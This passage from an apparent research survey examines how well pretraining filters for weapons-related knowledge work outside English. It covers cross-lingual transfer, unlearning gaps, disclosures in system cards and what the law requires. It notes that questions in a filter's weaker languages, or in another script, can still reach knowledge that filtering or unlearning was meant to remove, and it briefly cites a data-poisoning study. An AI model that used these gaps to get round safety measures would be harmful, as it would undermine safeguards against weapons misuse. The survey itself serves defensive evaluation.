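Agreement between model judges and people varies widely. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.2 and two people, though native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers and the rest went through Google Translate. In a study of South Asian languages that the survey discusses, Watts and colleagues found that model judges agreed less with people when scoring answers one at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Labelling documents as hazardous also involves judging them one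 at a time. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in English and seven African languages, also found that agreement falls in languages with less text and in non-Latin scripts.

Some researchers check instead whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. This needs no native speakers, but as *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out, a judge can be consistently wrong. Results in *When Languages Disagree* (2026) show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Of six sets of questions, its basic judge was most consistent across languages (kappa 0.55) on one where it got only 56% right. On the set where it was most accurate, at 74%, its kappa was 0.24.

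A judge's false alarms are manageable, because people can review whatever it flags. Its misses are more serious, especially if it misses the same documents as the filter. Suppose a filter catches 50 of 100 hazardous documents, and the judge recognises all of those but only five of the other 50. Measured recall would then be 50 out of 55, or 91%, when the true figure is 50%. The judge and the filter could easily miss the same documents if the language model used as the judge, or a closely related one, had labelled the filter's training examples.

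Developers could also have a native speaker correct a machine translation of the document, then have a biologist who doesn't know the language judge the English version. The native speaker doesn't have to know which details are dangerous, but without scientific training they may not notice when the program has mistranslated a reagent or a quantity.

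## What a model learns from the hazardous text a filter missed

If a filter misses most of the hazardous text in Hausa, whether the model becomes dangerous depends on how much text got through, whether it contains anything missing from the English text left after filtering, and whether the model can use what it learned in Hausa when asked in English. Researchers have measured the effect of quantity and the transfer between languages, mostly in small models and on harmless subjects. They have paid much less attention to what the missed text contains.

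### Small labelling errors weaken a filter quickly

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of educational English web pages, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest, and measured how well the models predicted medical articles. When they filtered out whole documents, the largest model predicted the articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

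These results depend on an accurate classifier. To simulate a worse one, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their token classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped a random share of them in both directions. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of flipped labels, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.89, flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first small increases in error removed much of the filter's effect, and further increases did less damage.

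Lowering the classifier's threshold strengthened the filter again. It removed more medical text but also more harmless text, and the models got worse at everything, though the larger ones could recover some of the loss by learning from the harmless text that remained. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets a low threshold and trains a large enough model. However, they tested the lower thresholds on their best classifier, without flipped labels. A low threshold also can't correct a poor ranking of documents, and an English classifier may well rank Telugu documents poorly.

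Their errors were random, while a filter built from English makes errors that cluster by language. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of hazardous tokens. If the misses are random, the model trains on about 50 scattered words of each 1,000-word protocol. If the misses are all in one language, the filter removes most protocols and leaves a few intact, with every step in order. An intact protocol probably teaches a model more than the same number of scattered words, but that knowledge may be hard to use in other languages.

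### What GPT-2 learned from leftover French

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French from text that a filter missed. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they removed non-English pages from the model's 40 gigabytes of web text and were surprised that it could still translate some French. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the training data, 0.025% of the total. Researchers who trained translation programs without pairs of translated sentences normally used about 500 times as much French.

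BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. GPT-2 had learned to read a little French, scoring 11.5 from French into English, while the best program trained without paired examples scored 33.5. GPT-2 could hardly write French, scoring 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

Ten megabytes of French is a tiny share of the corpus but still roughly 1.6 million words, as much as a few hundred scientific papers. The French was also unusually instructive. In the examples Radford and colleagues give, an English translation often follows the French phrase, as when a news story quotes a politician and then explains the quotation in English. A Russian laboratory protocol is much less likely to come with a translation.

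Other English models resemble GPT-2 in this respect. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that six supposedly English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. Only 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English encoder, was in other languages. After further training on labelled examples, RoBERTa identified parts of speech in those languages almost as well as the multilingual encoder XLM-R, trailing it by 2.65 points on average. Its results in a language depended more on how much text it had seen in that language than on the language's similarity to English.

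These models learned grammar and vocabulary, and every page in a language contains examples of both. A particular laboratory method may appear on only a few pages, so a model could learn to read Russian from the same amount of leftover text without learning that method.

### Whether the missed text adds anything

Much hazardous knowledge exists in several languages. A missed Russian paper adds little if the model can learn the same facts from English documents that also got through, and the number of those documents matters a great deal. If an English filter misses each hazardous document with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* documents containing a fact survives is

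1 − 0.95^*n*

If a filter misses 5% of hazardous documents, each independently, the chance that at least one document containing a given fact gets through is over 99% for a fact in 100 documents, 64% for a fact in 20 documents and 23% for a fact in five. Widely published facts will probably survive in English anyway. For rarer facts, the filter may remove every English source, and a Russian document could then be the only one left.

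The dominance of English in science is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the missed text should be compared only with the English literature that remains after filtering. A Russian review that repeats well-known English papers can teach a model what the filter removed. A better English filter makes such a review more useful to an attacker, because less of the same information remains in English.

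Some documents also contain facts that English sources lack. Wikipedia has many harmless examples. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) collected articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions, such as one on the German actor who dubs Brad Pitt. But it deliberately left out science and general knowledge, so it does not show how much technical knowledge is confined to one language. The searches of the Apertus data for chemical names found relevant vocabulary outside English but did not compare the content of those pages with English ones.

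### Whether knowledge crosses between languages

A model can translate well between two languages and still fail to use facts it learned in one of them when answering in the other. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a "crosslingual knowledge barrier" and reports it for both general and specialised knowledge.

Goldman and colleagues turned their Wikipedia articles into 384 questions and translated each question into the other 11 languages. Their transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the original article's language that the model also answered correctly in translation.

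| Model | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17.2% |

The scores seem to include the questions in the original language, which count as correct by definition. Without them, Gemini's score would be about 62% and Olmo's about 10%. Some of the apparent transfer may also be direct learning, because a fact with no Wikipedia article in Japanese may still appear elsewhere on the Japanese web.

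Script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it had learned in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses Latin letters, but only 23.5% of those it had learned in Portuguese to Japanese. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages but 59.6% into Hindi. Hints in the prompt raised a smaller Gemini model's score from 62.3% to 70.0% when they named the original language, and to 75.8% when they also gave the article's title. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better, although among seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, transfer improved only slightly beyond 14 billion parameters.

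#### The value of reading a fact in another language

Since few researchers know what a large model has read, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as the name of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed documents about them into the training data of bilingual models, so that each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Then they fitted a line to the models' scores on multiple-choice questions:

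accuracy in A = *α* + *β*<sub>A</sub> × (exposures in A) + *β*<sub>B</sub> × (exposures in B)

The ratio *β*<sub>B</sub>/*β*<sub>A</sub> compares how much a model learns from reading a fact once in language B with how much it learns from reading it once in language A. A ratio of 1 means the model learns equally well from either language, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing it reads in language B transfers to language A.

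In models with 360 million parameters, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. By that second average, reading a fact 100 times in Russian helped a model answer in English about as much as reading it twice in English. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average ratio for English and Arabic was 5.9%.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. Even at 7 billion parameters, the models transferred nothing they learned from one copy to the other, so separate tokens are enough to block transfer even when grammar and subject matter are the same. When they replaced each Russian word with an English equivalent before training, keeping the Russian word order, the ratio rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without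 translating the words didn't help, and sharing only part of the vocabulary helped little, so the Latin species names in a Russian paper may not help a model use the paper's other contents in English.

The ratio is only an approximation, because accuracy rises quickly with the first exposures and more slowly later. None of the tested languages uses the Latin alphabet. German or Spanish text, which shares many words with English, could well transfer better.

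Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed real facts from a model's Persian training text but kept them in the English. They deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 people, places and other subjects, then continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on the remaining Persian text. They tested the model on these subjects in Persian, with five answer options per question. It got 39.9% of the facts it had learned in English right, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on the complete Persian text. It got 24.4% of the facts it had not learned in English right, about the same as a model never trained on Persian.

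Some knowledge therefore crossed from English to Persian, but hardly any of it was about rare subjects. The model got 46–51% of facts right for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million English mentions, but for subjects with fewer than 1,000, it scored close to what would be expected without any transfer. Knowledge from a missed Russian document would have to transfer in the opposite direction, into English, but hazardous methods are also likely to be rare.

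A filter that removes only the most explicit passages may still let a model learn the facts in them. In the same experiment, when Oji and colleagues deleted only sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the model got 48.9% of the known facts right instead of 39.9%. They suspect it learned the missing facts from the surrounding sentences.

These low figures are compatible with the much higher ones from ECLeKTic. If a large model has read a fact many times in German, even inefficient transfer could be enough for it to answer correctly in Indonesian. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model has the knowledge but makes more random errors when asked in a different language. If so, asking several times and comparing the answers could recover some of that knowledge.

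### Asking in the language of the missed text

Weak transfer between languages offers little protection against a user who can ask in the original language. Suppose a hazardous fact appears in 100 English and 100 Russian documents, and the filter catches 95% of the English ones but only 10% of the Russian ones. The training data then still contains the fact in 5 English and 90 Russian documents. At a transfer ratio of 1.9%, the 90 Russian documents help someone who asks in English less than two English documents would. Someone who asks in Russian benefits from all 90, and can use a translation program for the question and the answer.

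An English test such as WMDP would therefore make this filter look far more successful than it is. The test would miss hazardous knowledge that the model learned in another language and can't readily use in English, but an attacker could still get it by asking in that language.

A question in English may even be enough to retrieve what a model learned, if the answer can be in Russian. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families on facts, mostly about invented authors, in one of 27 languages. They then tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script, measuring the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigned to the correct answer. Next, they tried to erase the facts in the training language with three unlearning methods, RMU, SimNPO and GradDiff. The percentages below show how much of the learned access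 each method removed.

| Question and answer | Gain from learning | Removed by RMU | Removed by SimNPO | Removed by GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the original language | +0.82 | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Question in another language, answer in the original | +0.47 | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Both in another language | +0.09 | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |

The models kept more than half of the gain when only the question was in a different language, but very little when the answer had to be in that language too. Apparently, they could connect a question in another language with a fact but had trouble expressing the fact in that language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with large improvements when models could answer in a language in which they had learned the facts.

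This is the strongest evidence here that text a filter missed in one language could help a user of another. But Skow and colleagues added their facts in extra training after pretraining, which teaches a model a small set of facts more thoroughly than a few pages in a huge corpus would. They also supplied the answers they scored, so a model asked in English might not produce the Russian answer unless told to.

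### What unlearning leaves behind

Erasing a fact from a model in one language, such as English, can leave much of it accessible in others, which suggests that the model doesn't store each fact just once for all languages. After unlearning with RMU in one language, the model lost at least 90% of its access to the facts in only 18% of the other languages, and in the worst one it kept 75% on average. GradDiff reached the 90% mark in 71% of the other languages. But its average reduction was 110.5%, so access fell below the level of a model that had never learned the facts, which may partly reflect wider damage to the model.

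Several other studies also found that forgetting transfers poorly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes unlearning as largely specific to the language used, with clear asymmetries. In one example, unlearning in French disturbed the model's English answers more than unlearning in English disturbed its French ones. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) measured how much knowledge that was no longer accessible in one language survived in languages left out of the unlearning, on a scale where zero means none survived. The score was 0.05 when English was the starting point and 0.06 to 0.20 for seven other languages.

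Some evidence suggests that models store knowledge in a form shared across languages. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, unlearning in one language did more damage in another when questions in the first could also draw out answers in the second. The correlation was moderate (0.50), so these links explain only part of the pattern.

If a model unlearns a fact in one language but still knows it in another, that doesn't prove it stores the fact separately for each language. In one example from Skow and colleagues, a model was trained to unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to almost zero when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Devanagari. Both versions were in Hindi and had the same answer, so the training probably blocked one way of reaching the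 fact without removing it from the model.

This gives developers a reason not to rely on English unlearning to remove what a model learned from hazardous text that an English filter missed. The unlearning could have little effect in the same languages where the filter misses the most.

### Confining what slips through

Another approach is to assume that a filter will miss some text and try to limit where the model stores what it learns from that text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by trying to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish. They trained the model, which had 64 million parameters, on simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation.

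They set aside a small part of the model, including one of 32 attention heads, for Spanish. Documents labelled as Spanish could change only this part. They switched it off for some of the English documents, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. All other documents trained the whole model. After training, they deleted the Spanish part.

To imitate a classifier that misses text, the researchers left a random share of the Spanish unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once a little of this text got through. With their method, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, taught the finished model only as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary one, a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

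The method works because unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the part of the model that already handles Spanish. But it also leaves the model weaker in English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the finished model was only about as good at English as an ordinarily filtered model 80% of the way through training.

The result is encouraging, but it covers missed text in only one language, and unlabelled Spanish stories closely resemble labelled ones. If a developer labelled only English hazards, what the model learned from unlabelled Russian protocols would need to end up in the same part of the model as the English material. The weak transfer that Gaber and colleagues found gives reason to doubt that it would. Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method again did better than filtering at a given level of general knowledge, but that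 test was entirely in English.

### How much the gap matters

One view is that the gap between languages matters little, because most technical literature is in English and a good English filter removes most of the danger. The large citation indexes list mainly English papers, but they favour English-language journals and cover few old institute reports or forum posts. Most of the missed documents may also be in English, even if recall is highest in English. Restoring a broad field of knowledge also seems to take a lot of text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed behind the unfiltered one even after training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, models trained on filtered data needed 85–92 million tokens of biology to catch up.

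The opposing view is that a few specialised documents can be enough to teach a model a dangerous skill. Shilov and colleagues cite a data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. But an attacker designs such documents to change a model's behaviour, whereas ordinary papers would have to teach it a difficult procedure. Rathi and Radford also worry that very large models could learn dangerous skills from a few missed samples. In their own experiments so far, filtering instead became more effective as models grew, but those models were far smaller than today's strongest.

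The two views are partly about different kinds of knowledge. The recovery experiments measure a model's knowledge of a whole field by averaging over hundreds of test questions, so a few documents make little difference to the result. An attacker may need only one missing step, and the average would hardly change if the model learned it. None of these experiments tested whether a large model can learn such a step from a handful of documents in one language and use it correctly.

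On the present evidence, the gap is more worrying for Russian or Chinese than for Hausa. Russian and Chinese have large scientific literatures, so the text a filter misses is more likely to repeat hazardous information and to include details missing from the rest of the training data. Many people can also ask questions in these languages. Small languages probably have too little hazardous text to restore a model's knowledge of a filtered field.

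Researchers could test this directly without using dangerous material. They could train one model on an English and Russian corpus with medicine filtered out of only the English part, and a second model with medicine removed from both parts. Testing both models in each language would show how much medical knowledge the first model gained from the Russian text and whether it could use that knowledge to answer questions in English. Using invented facts, like those of Gaber and colleagues, would also let researchers count how many missed documents it takes for a model to learn a fact.

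## What developers report about their filters by language

No one seems to have published the share of hazardous text that a weapons-related data filter catches in any language other than English. Some developers may have measured it privately, but outsiders have to rely on research papers, system cards (the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models) and a few legally required documents. Most of these cover data filtering in a sentence or two.

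### The most detailed descriptions

O'Brien and colleagues published the code for their filter, the models they trained with it, and the precision and recall of their keyword list. They withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. Their corpus was English, so they had almost no results to break down by language. In their limitations section, they discuss the small size of the models, the reliance on multiple-choice questions and the difficulty of defining dangerous knowledge, but not other languages. Elsewhere, they list the web's many languages among the reasons large datasets are hard to curate.

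They also expect making the filter more accurate to be "a tractable engineering problem". That is plausible for English, where they had tens of thousands of labelled papers, but less clearly true for a language with no labelled papers.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic give F1 scores for several classifiers and test results for the finished models, but they don't name any languages or break down the results by language. Their suggestions for future work include influence functions, a technique for finding the training documents that most affect a model's answers. This could in principle find a harmful Russian document without a Russian classifier. But if the model were questioned in English and applied little of what it learned from Russian text, the technique would probably find mostly English documents.

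Hernández-Cano and colleagues are more open about languages, although their Apertus filter targets toxicity. They name the nine languages it covers and plot the distribution of toxicity scores in each, with a line marking the top 5% that they removed. They chose each classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples, but don't report those accuracies in their account of the filter. The plots don't show whether the high-scoring documents are actually toxic.

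The filters' coverage is also slightly unclear. In one passage, the developers report toxicity filtering for only nine languages, but in another they report no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 largest languages. Most likely, quality filtering covered 20 languages and toxicity filtering covered nine, since the developers describe toxicity classifiers only for those nine.

But they released the classifiers and the code that rebuilds the training data. Anyone with labelled Polish documents could use them to measure the Polish classifier's recall, which is impossible with a filter that a company keeps private.

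They also report one removal rate separately for English. Dropping websites that had opted out of AI crawling removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of multilingual ones. This was easy to measure because the filter depends on a page's web address. It would be just as easy to count what a hazard filter removed in each language, but harder to count what it missed.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

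By the summer of 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, according to O'Brien and colleagues, who cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that none of these developers gave precise details about what it filtered, how much, by what method, or how it judged the results.

Outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's filters from its documents. In August 2025, the company released gpt-oss, two language models whose weights anyone can download. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training data of "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. It describes the hazard filter in one sentence, which says that OpenAI removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters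 from the earlier GPT-4o. If those filters miss hazardous text in some language, similar text probably reached gpt-oss's training data too.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on how far attackers could retrain gpt-oss to do harm, reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The paper doesn't name the datasets or their languages. Halving a dataset is a weak way to remove a particular fact. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in five of them would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of surviving in at least one.

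The model card does give results by language for general knowledge. OpenAI tested the models on MMMLU, a version of the MMLU test professionally translated into 14 languages, which don't include Russian. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 90.0% on the English original, 85.9% in Spanish, 82.2% in Hindi, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. Guessing would score 25%. The model can evidently use a good deal of academic knowledge in all of these languages, so it is reasonable to ask how much hazardous knowledge it can use in them.

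OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it used its Moderation API (a service that flags harmful content) and other safety classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive material out of the training data. Its only example was sexual material, including content involving minors. The Moderation API is one of the few named parts of a data filter that outsiders have tested in several languages, although they tested it on chat prompts. It flagged none of the harmful Burmese prompts in tests by Tasawong and colleagues. OpenAI may have used a different version or different thresholds for training data, and the other classifiers may have caught what the API missed. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for figures by language.

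The later descriptions are vaguer. For a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentioned safety classifiers but no longer mentioned the Moderation API. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says only that the data was "filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. A separate document on the same model, required by EU law, mentions filtering for safety several times, so the vaguer wording doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped removing hazardous text.

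OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* also uses MMMLU, this time to test gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to written rules. The model scores about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss models, which shows that the additional training did not damage its general knowledge in the languages tested. MMMLU doesn't measure how well the model spots violations in those languages. Abdullahi and colleagues did test this, and both versions scored much lower in African languages than in English.

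NVIDIA has published more than this for a guard model. Joshi and colleagues reported recall separately for English, Arabic, Chinese and Thai. These figures cover only chat messages, and a developer with an excellent guard model in Thai could still have no Thai data filter.

The table compares what the main documents disclose about data filters.

| Source | Languages the filter covers | Published tests of the filter | Results by language |
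|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | English | Precision and recall of the keyword list, scores of the trained models | None (English only) |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | F1 on synthetic documents, scores of the trained models | None |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues (toxicity) | Nine, all named | Distribution of scores | Distributions only, no recall |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Not stated | None in the account of the data | None |
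| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | None in the account of the data | None |

None of these sources explains why it doesn't report recall by language. Chen and colleagues come closest when they say they had no labelled data, a problem that would be even greater in other languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that they left small languages unfiltered because there was too little text, but not why they omitted the accuracy of the nine classifiers they did train.

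### How technical reports usually describe filtering

Developers across the industry commonly describe their filters only briefly. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models, the latest from 2024. The review shows how much developers tend to say about filtering, but not how many filter for weapons knowledge, because it focused on content that harms groups facing discrimination.

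They sorted the methods into eight types, including toxicity classifiers, word lists, lists of banned websites and selection by human reviewers. For ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova, they found no mention of a filter for harmful content. For a few others, the developers say only that they filtered according to their own policies. Gemini's developers, for instance, write that they filter "to remove harmful content based on our policies".

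Stranisci and Hardmeier also report that the developers of early models such as BERT mostly ignored harmful content. Some later teams published their filters, and the C4 corpus was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent developers tend to release neither their code nor their results. Many follow the standard templates for documenting a model but fill them with generic statements. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without further detail.

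Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier on different varieties of English. This is the closest thing to a result by language in the review by Stranisci and Hardmeier, who call it a notable exception.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on English web pages and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. The Shutterstock list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter that favours pages similar to those shared on Reddit removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men. So filters can treat groups very differently even within one language, and which group loses more mentions depends on the filter. Measuring this requires running the filters, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the GPT-4o filters in Russian or Hindi.

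### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. Developers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

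In one field of the form, developers are asked to "describe the languages covered by the training data", with a focus on the EU's official languages, which don't include Russian, Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. Developers report the total amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges and don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so an outsider can't work out how much text a model was trained on in any one language.

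Another field covers the removal of content illegal under EU law. The Commission mentions child abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works, and gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of ways to remove such content. A terrorist's bomb manual might count as illegal content, but a research paper on a pathogen is normally legal, so a developer can fill in the field without mentioning a hazard filter. The Commission also says that developers don't have to reveal trade secrets or specific details of internal practices.

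OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed example of such a form. OpenAI describes the data as multilingual, "with strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of text in the EU's official languages and others. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. This list is hardly more specific than the Commission's list of examples.

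The summary gives some idea of where hazardous text in other languages could come from. OpenAI's sources include academic and patent repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", though the summary doesn't name individual sites. The data also includes images of text and over a million hours each of audio and video, which OpenAI uses partly through transcripts. A filter for any language would therefore have to work on lecture transcripts as well as web pages.

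In California, the main rule is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model. The report must list "the languages supported by the frontier model", but this list doesn't show in which languages anyone has tested the model's safety.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must also describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. A hazard filter could count as one of these measures, but the law doesn't specifically require developers to report on training-data filters or give results by language. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the omission where those concerns permit. They might well be allowed to withhold a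 list of the languages in which a filter works worst, since an attacker could use it to choose which language to ask in.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Much of the text that a filter misses comes from public web pages. If a model repeats, in English, a procedure from a Russian-language forum, a developer might argue that the information was already public. The law doesn't specify whether a page in another language counts as a substantially similar form.

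### What an outsider would need to see

Four figures for each major language would provide much of the evidence needed to test a developer's claim that its multilingual model lacks hazardous knowledge.

- The amount of text the model trained on, with scientific and technical text counted separately. A filter that misses 90% of the hazardous documents in a language matters little if there were only three of them.
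- The filter's recall at the threshold the developer actually used. The developer should also say how many hazardous documents were in the test and whether native authors or a translation program wrote them.
- The scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model on a test of hazardous knowledge, with both questions and answers in that language. The unfiltered model can be a smaller one trained only for this comparison.
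- The filtered model's score on general knowledge in the same language, to show whether it knows the language well enough for the hazard test to mean anything.

To summarise the third figure, a developer can count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, as Chen and colleagues did:

knowledge left = (filtered score − 25%) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

The following results are invented.

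| Language | General knowledge | Hazard test, unfiltered | Hazard test, filtered | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 65% | 33% | 20% |
| Russian | 85% | 61% | 55% | 83% |
| Yoruba | 62% | 31% | 30% | 83% |

A developer who published only the English row could truthfully say that the filter removed four fifths of the measured knowledge. The Russian row shows that most of it is still available to anyone who asks in Russian. The Yoruba row is very weak evidence, although it looks equally bad, because the model barely beats guessing in Yoruba with or without the filter. With the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, a score of about 30% has a margin of error of about three points in each direction, so the share of knowledge left could be almost anything.

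The filtered model scores 30% in Yoruba and 33% in English. The lower Yoruba score reflects the model's weakness in the language rather than the filter, since the unfiltered model scores only 31% in Yoruba.

Outsiders can produce some of these figures for models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss, by translating WMDP and running it themselves. They can't produce the unfiltered score, because OpenAI hasn't released a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter. Refusals would also make a closed chatbot harder to test.

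Translating the existing WMDP questions would cost much less than writing a new test. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and questions, all in English. MMMLU shows that professional translators can translate a test into 14 languages. A developer worried about pointing attackers to the weakest language could give the full table to an outside evaluator and publish only the lowest recall, without naming the language.
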